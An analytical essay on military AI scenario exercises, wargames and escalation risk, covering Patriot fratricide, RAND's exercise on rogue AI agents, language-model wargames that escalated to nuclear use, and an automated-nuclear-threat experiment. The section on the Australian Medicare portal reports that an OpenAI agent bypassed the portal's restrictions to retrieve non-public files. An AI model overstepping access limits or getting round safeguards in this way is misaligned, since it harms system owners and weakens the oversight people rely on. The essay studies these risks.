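In April 2003, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, and the pilot was killed, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). More people had agreed on the target than many proposals for human control would require. In the 1979 NORAD false alarm, officers had separate sensors that contradicted the display. Adding another person may achieve little if that person has no independent information.

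The rate at which US Patriot units mistakenly shot down friendly aircraft looks very different when measured per flight than per engagement. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by these units, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, puts the number of coalition flights at 41,000. The two shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 flights, but 18% of engagements. If the same batteries had guarded a border in peacetime, with no enemy missiles to shoot at, every engagement would have been an error.

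Hawley traces the errors to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem and operators' training did not cover it. A fictional system with a similar history would be more realistic than one with a fault that nobody could have known about.

The Tornado's loss did not turn Britain against the United States, because the British government had no reason to think the attack was deliberate. The two countries were fighting on the same side, and their investigators shared information openly, with the British given access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from US witnesses. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, said in a written statement to parliament that no single cause was to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story,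 reports that US investigators found the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules.

Britain published its summary almost 14 months after the shootdown. If a US battery shot down a Chinese jet in peacetime, Chinese leaders would have to decide within days how to respond, probably without access to the battery's records. Even if the technical error were identical to the one in Kuwait, whether a war followed would depend on whether they believed it was an error.

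### A cyberattack of unknown origin

Leaders may also have to respond before they know who attacked them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise that examined this problem. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times from spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former US government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

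The exercise started in open crisis, after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. Participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the second turn, set one week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were still spreading.

In the first turn, the participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad international coalition against terrorists, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

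The advisers should weigh the harm from each possible mistake before acting against the most likely culprit. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that China carried out the attack. Failing to respond to a real Chinese attack would cause 100 units of harm, while mobilising against an innocent China would cause 300. The expected harm is then 0.4 × 300 = 120 from mobilising and 0.6 × 100 = 60 from waiting. With these values, the advisers should wait unless they are more than 75% sure that China was responsible.

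Fear of further attacks made it hard for RAND's participants to wait and pushed them towards more aggressive responses. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure defences and isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised. They also wanted a back channel to China for dealing with rogue AI, similar to the incident channel the two governments agreed to create in 2026.

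In RAND's 2020 game, the players knew whose destroyer was blockading the port but not why. The 2025 participants did not even know who the attacker was. Nobody played China, and the second turn was the same whatever the participants advised. Smith and colleagues also do not report how many participants favoured each response, so the exercise is better evidence that the responses conflict than of which one a government would choose.

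The imagined attack goes well beyond most known cases. Sulmeyer (2026) finds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have largely failed to achieve strategic effects. He expects AI to change this, mainly by making up for the shortage of expert hackers.

### The OpenAI agent in an Australian portal

In June 2026, an internal AI agent at OpenAI, assigned to research medical spending, got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When the portal blocked some information, the agent bypassed the restrictions and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

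Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages released in parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
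| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The government announces it |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the intrusion, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion.

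The Australian government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI incidents and started a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as calling the impact "relatively minor". The incident also gave the government another reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The government treated the incident as a matter of cyber security and a company's conduct, and did not suggest that the United States had attacked.

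OpenAI answered the question that RAND's participants were stuck on when it emailed Australia to say whose agent it was, describe what the agent had done and offer supporting evidence. An armed force would be much less willing to share this information with a rival, not least because its records could reveal which other networks the system had entered.

The agent's purpose was also easy to believe. It was looking for health statistics, and no government had sent it. If a military system entered a rival's network, the rival would have good reason to suspect that somebody had ordered the intrusion, even if the system had exceeded its instructions. A list of file names from an early-warning network could also look like preparation for an attack, whereas a similar list from a health portal is an embarrassment.

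Australia could respond by complaining to a company and writing new laws, and as a US ally it had no reason to fear that troops would follow the agent. A rival may have few options between protest and retaliation. Albanese took the 83-day silence as a sign that OpenAI had been too slow, but a rival government might take it as a sign that Washington had been hiding something and would have kept hiding it if it could.

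A scenario builder could start from the Australian incident and change its facts one at a time. In the first version, the portal belongs to China's health ministry, and Beijing has to decide whether an American company was working for US intelligence. In the next, the agent belongs to the US armed forces, and in the one after that, it enters a military network during a dispute over Taiwan. Experts could then say which change they expect would lead the victim's government to stop complaining and start preparing its forces.

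## What scenario exercises can and cannot establish

The exercises on military AI start at different points, involve different kinds of players and record different outcomes. In the table, a run is one complete game or one workshop session.

| Exercise | Starts in | Role of the AI | Players | Runs | Outcome measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Escalation* (film and backstory) | Peace; the crisis itself starts in tension | Advises commanders and automates alerts | None | One story | None | Scripted nuclear war |
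| RAND, 2020 | Tension | Directs much of China's force; runs uncrewed craft and defences | People | 1 | Sequence of moves | China attacks the allied fleets after a series of misjudgements |
| CSIS, 2023 | Between tension and open crisis | Belongs to the rival; only one group knows its extent | 29 security professionals | 2 | Severity of responses | Players who knew less struck harder in the last round |
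| Stanford, 2023–24 | Open crisis | Defends a US fleet | 107 experts, later 214 | 21 teams, later 48 | Orders and responses | Among 21 teams, only China's behaviour had a clear effect |
| George Mason, Taiwan, 2023 | Open crisis | Replaces the US security council | People and GPT-4 | 1 with each council | Decisions and China's reply | GPT-4 held back more; China seized outlying islands |
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Peace, a cyberattack or an invasion | Leads eight countries | 5 language models | 150 | Escalation score, violent acts | Every model escalated early |
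| Payne, 2026 | Tension or open crisis | Leads two nuclear powers | 3 language models | 21 | Highest step reached | Tactical nuclear level in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson, 2026 | Open crisis | Leads two nuclear powers | Language models | A few of each of 3 versions | War or nuclear use | Nuclear use once Red had orders to win |
| George Mason, Arctic, 2025 | Open crisis | Plays Russia | 15 NATO representatives against ChatGPT | 1 | Realism of Russia's moves | Steady pressure without war |
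| RAND, "Robot Insurgency", 2025 | Open crisis | Turns out to be the attacker | 50 officials and analysts | 4 | Advice to the president | The best reply depends on who attacked |
| SIPRI, 2025 | Not published | Military AI in three scenarios | Diplomats and experts | 1 | Discussion | Not published |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2025 | Peace or tension | Part of nuclear command in four worlds | More than 60 experts | 1 | Risks and safeguards | Worlds and questions, without the groups' answers |
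| Atlantic Council, 2026 | War | Guides a drone swarm | Workshop participants | 1 | Ranking of responses | Diplomacy and jamming came first |

### Where the results agree and conflict

Human players did not go from peace to war through their own decisions in any of these exercises. The Institute for Security and Technology's groups discussed peaceful scenarios but did not play them out. Only Rivera and colleagues started the players at peace and let them stay there, and those players were language models from 2023 or earlier. The exercises therefore provide some evidence of how people handle a crisis that involves AI, but almost no evidence of how often AI would cause one.

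In RAND's 2020 game, the Stanford game and the Atlantic Council's workshop, participants seem to have cared more about what the rival did, and who died, than about the software. But none of these exercises ran the same crisis without AI for comparison. The Stanford and Atlantic Council participants also probably came from similar Western security circles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between American and Chinese officers would be.

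The results for language models conflict more clearly. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's announcement of Payne's research, reports that 76% of his games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. GPT-4 was more restrained in the Taiwan game, as were League and Dawson's players at first. The games used different models, aims and permitted moves, so each result may be accurate for its own game.

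### Failures written into the script

In several exercises, the AI fails because the organisers decided it would. The Stanford weapon, for example, kills Chinese militiamen whatever the players order. Even a hundred such games would not show how often a real weapon would fire by mistake.

These exercises assume that a weapon fails so that they can study how people respond, much as a fire drill assumes a fire to find out whether people can leave the building. They aren't designed to measure how likely the failure is. The failures they assume are realistic in kind, since Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The approach is sound as long as the conclusion stays conditional and describes only how these players respond if a weapon kills by mistake.

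A script that contains only AI failures leaves out the errors that AI prevents. Keating notes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that the Pentagon's early AI projects began partly because officers were frustrated by data analysis failures that had led to the deaths of US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Suppose sailors misidentify 10 of every 1,000 ships they meet, while software misidentifies 4. A scenario about one of those 4 ships could be accurate in every detail and still falsely suggest to readers that the software had made the strait more dangerous. A fair comparison would also include human errors and uneventful days.

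AI Frontiers objects to the authority some designers give the AI. It argues that states will not let a model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, partly because so little training data exists and partly because a rival could manipulate the information the model receives. That argument is a strong reason not to read Payne's or Rivera's results as forecasts. The objection matters less for the Stanford game, in which the AI defends a fleet. Schneider told Keating that her scenario seemed futuristic when she began but now feels "a little bit less like science fiction".

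*The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reports that experts worry nuclear targeting decisions are becoming harder to separate from conventional ones. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to bring AI into nuclear command.

### Players without real stakes

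People who set aside a day for a US–China crisis game expect a crisis to happen. League and Dawson, in War on the Rocks, say that games give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. Players also risk little more than embarrassment, whereas a president who misjudges a nuclear crisis could lose a city.

A comparison between groups can be accurate even when a game's artificial setting biases the results. Suppose 30% of real governments would retaliate after a sailor's error and 50% after a software error, and the artificial setting adds 20 percentage points to both figures. The game would show 50% and 70%, which are both too high, but the 20-point difference between them would be correct. The comparison becomes inaccurate when the bias would push a figure above 100%. If the true figures were 75% and 95%, the game would show 95% and 100%, and the difference would shrink from 20 points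 to 5.

Organisers could reduce the bias by running some sessions in which the dispute dies down, without telling players which sessions those are. The bias has limits. Every group in the session Keating attended kept a person in control of firing, and George Mason's human council declined to fight for Kinmen and Matsu.

Americans often play the Chinese side, as they did in both of those exercises, which limits what the results can show about China. If US officials consistently expect Beijing to back down, that is still useful for planners to know, whether or not the officials are right. For evidence about China, organisers need Chinese participants, or at least specialists who can challenge the moves. SIPRI's workshop included experts from rival states, but they did not play against each other.

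Language models offer a cheaper but much weaker check. League and Dawson cite research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that models give answers more favourable to a country's regime when prompted in the language of a country that tightly controls its press. Organisers could run the same crisis in English, Mandarin and Russian and see whether the model's moves change. A change might only mean that the model had absorbed what Chinese state media tell the public, which is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders say to each other.

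### One detailed story and many possible ones

Detail makes a scenario feel more likely than it is, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. If a path to war requires five events in a row, each with a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole path has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

A scenario's low probability is not a reason to dismiss the danger, because the writer chose one story out of many. If there are 50 independent chains of this kind, each with a 0.24% chance of running to the end, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.0024)⁵⁰, or about 11%, which is a risk that a government should take seriously.

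The 11% figure depends heavily on the chains being independent. Real chains often share steps, such as a hotline that nobody answers. If all 50 chains began with the same three events and differed only in the last two, the chance that at least one led to war would fall to about 2.7%.

Shared steps are also good places to intervene. In the version with three shared events, a government that made one of them half as likely would halve the total risk. Blocking one of the 50 independent chains would reduce the total by only about a fiftieth. This is a reason to look for steps that recur across scenarios. One candidate is the belief that a person must have ordered what a machine did. It matters in *Artificial Escalation*, and the models in Payne's games also treated their rivals' accidents as deliberate attacks.

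### What repetition can fix

RAND played its 2020 game once, and a single game is very weak evidence of how often such a crisis would escalate. If organisers run a game *n* times and no run ends in fighting, the highest escalation rate compatible with this result, by the usual 95% standard, is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. At any higher rate, *n* peaceful runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

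If a game is run once and stays peaceful, the 95% upper confidence bound on its escalation rate is 95%. After 48 peaceful runs, the number of teams in the larger Stanford sample, the bound is about 6%, and getting it below 1% takes 299 peaceful runs. A single run that escalates is hardly more informative, since at the same confidence level the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. All these bounds apply only to the game that was run, with the same kind of players.

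League and Dawson want to treat analytic games as scientific experiments. Among the games they reviewed, most of those that their organisers call analytic lacked adequate tests of statistical significance, corrections for bias or enough control groups. League and Dawson concede that human players are hard to control, because their backgrounds differ and their state of mind changes from day to day. They think the full set of experiments would be too large for even a well-funded programme to run with human players.

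Language models make it easy to repeat an exercise many times, but repetition removes only random error. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a butcher's scale with a thumb resting on it: weighing the steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer. In their own Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier. The model seems to have been reproducing history, and a thousand more runs would only have made the invasion look inevitable.

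They suggest comparing the models with mathematically optimal play, historical cases and human players, while admitting that none of these fully solves the problem for nuclear war. They would begin with a few hundred runs of one scenario on one fixed version of a model, to find out whether the assigned aims or the list of moves produces escalation. A second study would gradually alter historical scenarios until the model stopped reciting the history. A third would repeat the work on other models. Both men work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which they name among the institutions that should cooperate on this research. They therefore have a professional interest in it, but the missing control groups are a real problem.

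Exploratory games need a different defence, because their organisers aim only to find possibilities, and each one has to turn up only once. If one group in ten would think of a certain dangerous move, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten different groups will think of it. Although changing the players and scenario between runs would ruin an experiment, organisers of exploratory games should therefore change the players and even the scenario.

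RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) makes suitably modest claims, offering only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays of a game called Breakwater. The game is about the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Researchers use it to study when the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry, by cyberattack or military force, to avoid losing the race, and how players' beliefs about the pace of AI progress affect the risks they take. A peacetime scenario suits the first question unusually well because the question concerns why a state that is not at war would choose to attack.

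Even a modest claim from a scenario exercise needs checking, because players can find a move that works only through a flaw in the rules, such as unlimited fuel for a drone.

### Probabilities within a scenario

Experts can also estimate the probability of the next step in a scenario without playing it out. In three workshops for *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025), subject experts and forecasters with strong records gave probabilities of escalation in specific, hypothetical scenarios of the kind policymakers might face.

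Forecasts from scenario exercises are conditional, meaning that they estimate the chance of escalation if the scenario has already happened. Researchers can combine them with forecasts of whether an event will happen. In the study by Wehsener and colleagues, for example, forecasters gave a 19% chance of a US–China air or naval incident with military casualties before 2028. If other experts thought that such an incident had a 2% chance of leading to war, the combined risk would be 0.19 × 0.02, or about 0.4%. Both groups would have to be judging the same sort of incident, since a collision and a missile strike could both kill sailors but might carry different risks of war.

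Kwong and colleagues were also interested in whether forecasting could identify the causes of disagreement and help resolve it. An invented case shows how this might work. After a patrol boat kills a fishing crew, one expert puts the chance of a naval battle at 37% and another at 9%. On further questioning, both say 5% if the two governments talk that day and 45% if they do not. The first expert thinks there is an 80% chance that nobody answers the hotline, and the second thinks 10%. Their forecasts differ only because they disagree about whether the hotline would be answered, which somebody could test.

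The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Nuclear Escalation Workshop* (2025) reproduces the scenarios as the participants received them, along with the assumptions about each country's military policies and capabilities. Anyone may reuse them for non-commercial purposes with credit. Other researchers can put the same questions to different experts, or add an AI system to one version of a scenario and compare the answers. They cannot do this with SIPRI's scenarios, which are unpublished.

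If a scenario never happens, nobody can check the forecasts made within it, and a forecaster's good record on elections or trade may not carry over to nuclear crises. The same problem affects a survey described by Harvard's Belfer Center, in which experts and forecasters estimated the chance that a nuclear war would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. Its organisers present forecasting as a complement to scenarios, wargames and other surveys, which also have limits.

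### An experiment on automated nuclear threats

The players in RAND's 2020 game switched their missile defences to full autonomy to show resolve. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested a far more dangerous version of that signal, a threat to let a computer launch nuclear weapons.

The theory starts from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other no choice but to swerve. A leader who threatens a nuclear-armed rival has trouble being believed, because carrying out the threat could mean national suicide. A computer does not take that risk into account unless someone programs it to. Handing the decision to a computer might therefore make the threat more credible, but also increase the risk of nuclear war.

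The scenario takes place in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, so it starts in war, although Britain has not yet joined the fighting. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. People keep control of the launch in one version, while in the other Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and US intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

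Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of parliament (MPs). The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| Question | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is Russia to use nuclear weapons if NATO defies the threat? | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% either way |
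| Should Britain join NATO in defying it? | Less support | Less support, but not significantly | About 9 points less support |
| How likely is Russia to use nuclear weapons by mistake? | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first sample, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary threat, but between 42% and 47% supported defying Putin, depending on the version. Participants in the second sample read milder wording that did not say a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. This may be why the effect on support was less clear.

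The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they thought Russia equally likely to fire in both versions yet were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and preferred not to take the risk. Backing down might also have seemed easier to justify to voters. The result could also be due to chance. A gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time on a single question, and at least once in three independent questions about 6% of the time. Schwartz and Horowitz registered their predictions in advance, so they at least did not invent the theory to fit the result.

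Each MP read both versions in random order, while each citizen read only one. Showing MPs both versions makes better use of a small sample, because each MP's two responses can be compared. It may also have helped the MPs guess what the researchers were testing, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite earlier research that found such designs valid.

The experiment avoids some of the weaknesses of the games. It has nearly 2,000 respondents and a control group of a kind. It also has no scripted malfunction, so the danger comes from AI that does what its owner wants. But the respondents made no further moves, and Russia could not react to them. In RAND's game, autonomy was a doubtful signal because the other side might not believe that the machine was really in control. The experiment also leaves out this doubt, because its intelligence report settles the question.

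The result matters for peacetime because a leader who expects automated threats to work has a reason to build such a system before any crisis begins. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that no state should build one, and they want more research on situations outside a crisis. They note that the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. A system like the one in the scenario would launch in response to a false alarm like NORAD's in 1979 unless its designers had built in independent checks.

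### Six ways AI could cause a war

Automated threats are one reason to fear military AI. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak accept that the danger exists but think war is unlikely. They examine six theories of how AI could cause a major war, which the exercises cover very unevenly.

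| Theory | How AI would contribute | Exercises that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the balance of power | An advantage from AI persuades leaders that aggression would succeed | None directly |
| Preventive war | Leaders attack before a rival gains such an advantage | Breakwater |
| Cheaper aggression | Lower human and material costs make war look affordable | RAND's 2020 game, in part |
| Social upheaval | Leaders respond to economic disruption by turning public anger against another country | None |
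| Accidents | AI takes military action that nobody intended | The Stanford game and "Robot Insurgency" |
| Distorted decisions | Software gives leaders wrong or very hawkish advice | The Taiwan game and the games between language models |

Burdette and colleagues conclude that these scenarios are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage a crisis, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures provide further protection. None of the real incidents, from the 1979 false alarm to the OpenAI agent's intrusion in Australia, led to war, which fits this view.

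The argument is weaker if AI erodes the restraints. Suppose a crisis becomes a war only if three independent safeguards all fail, and each works 90% of the time. The chance of war is then 0.1³, or 0.1%. If officers start trusting software too much and each safeguard works only 80% of the time, the chance rises eightfold to 0.2³, or 0.8%, though war is still unlikely in any one crisis.

Burdette and colleagues' conclusion covers only major wars that AI triggers directly. It does not rule out smaller clashes, or AI worsening a dispute that later becomes a war for other reasons. They rely on how leaders have behaved in the past, mostly without AI, so their confidence rests on judgement rather than a measured rate.

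A game could test part of the disagreement. Organisers would start the game in peacetime, let an AI system make a serious mistake, and give the players working hotlines, enough time and the freedom to apologise. They would then repeat the game, removing one safeguard at a time. If Burdette and colleagues are right, almost every group should resolve the crisis while the safeguards work. The later versions would show which safeguard the players had depended on.
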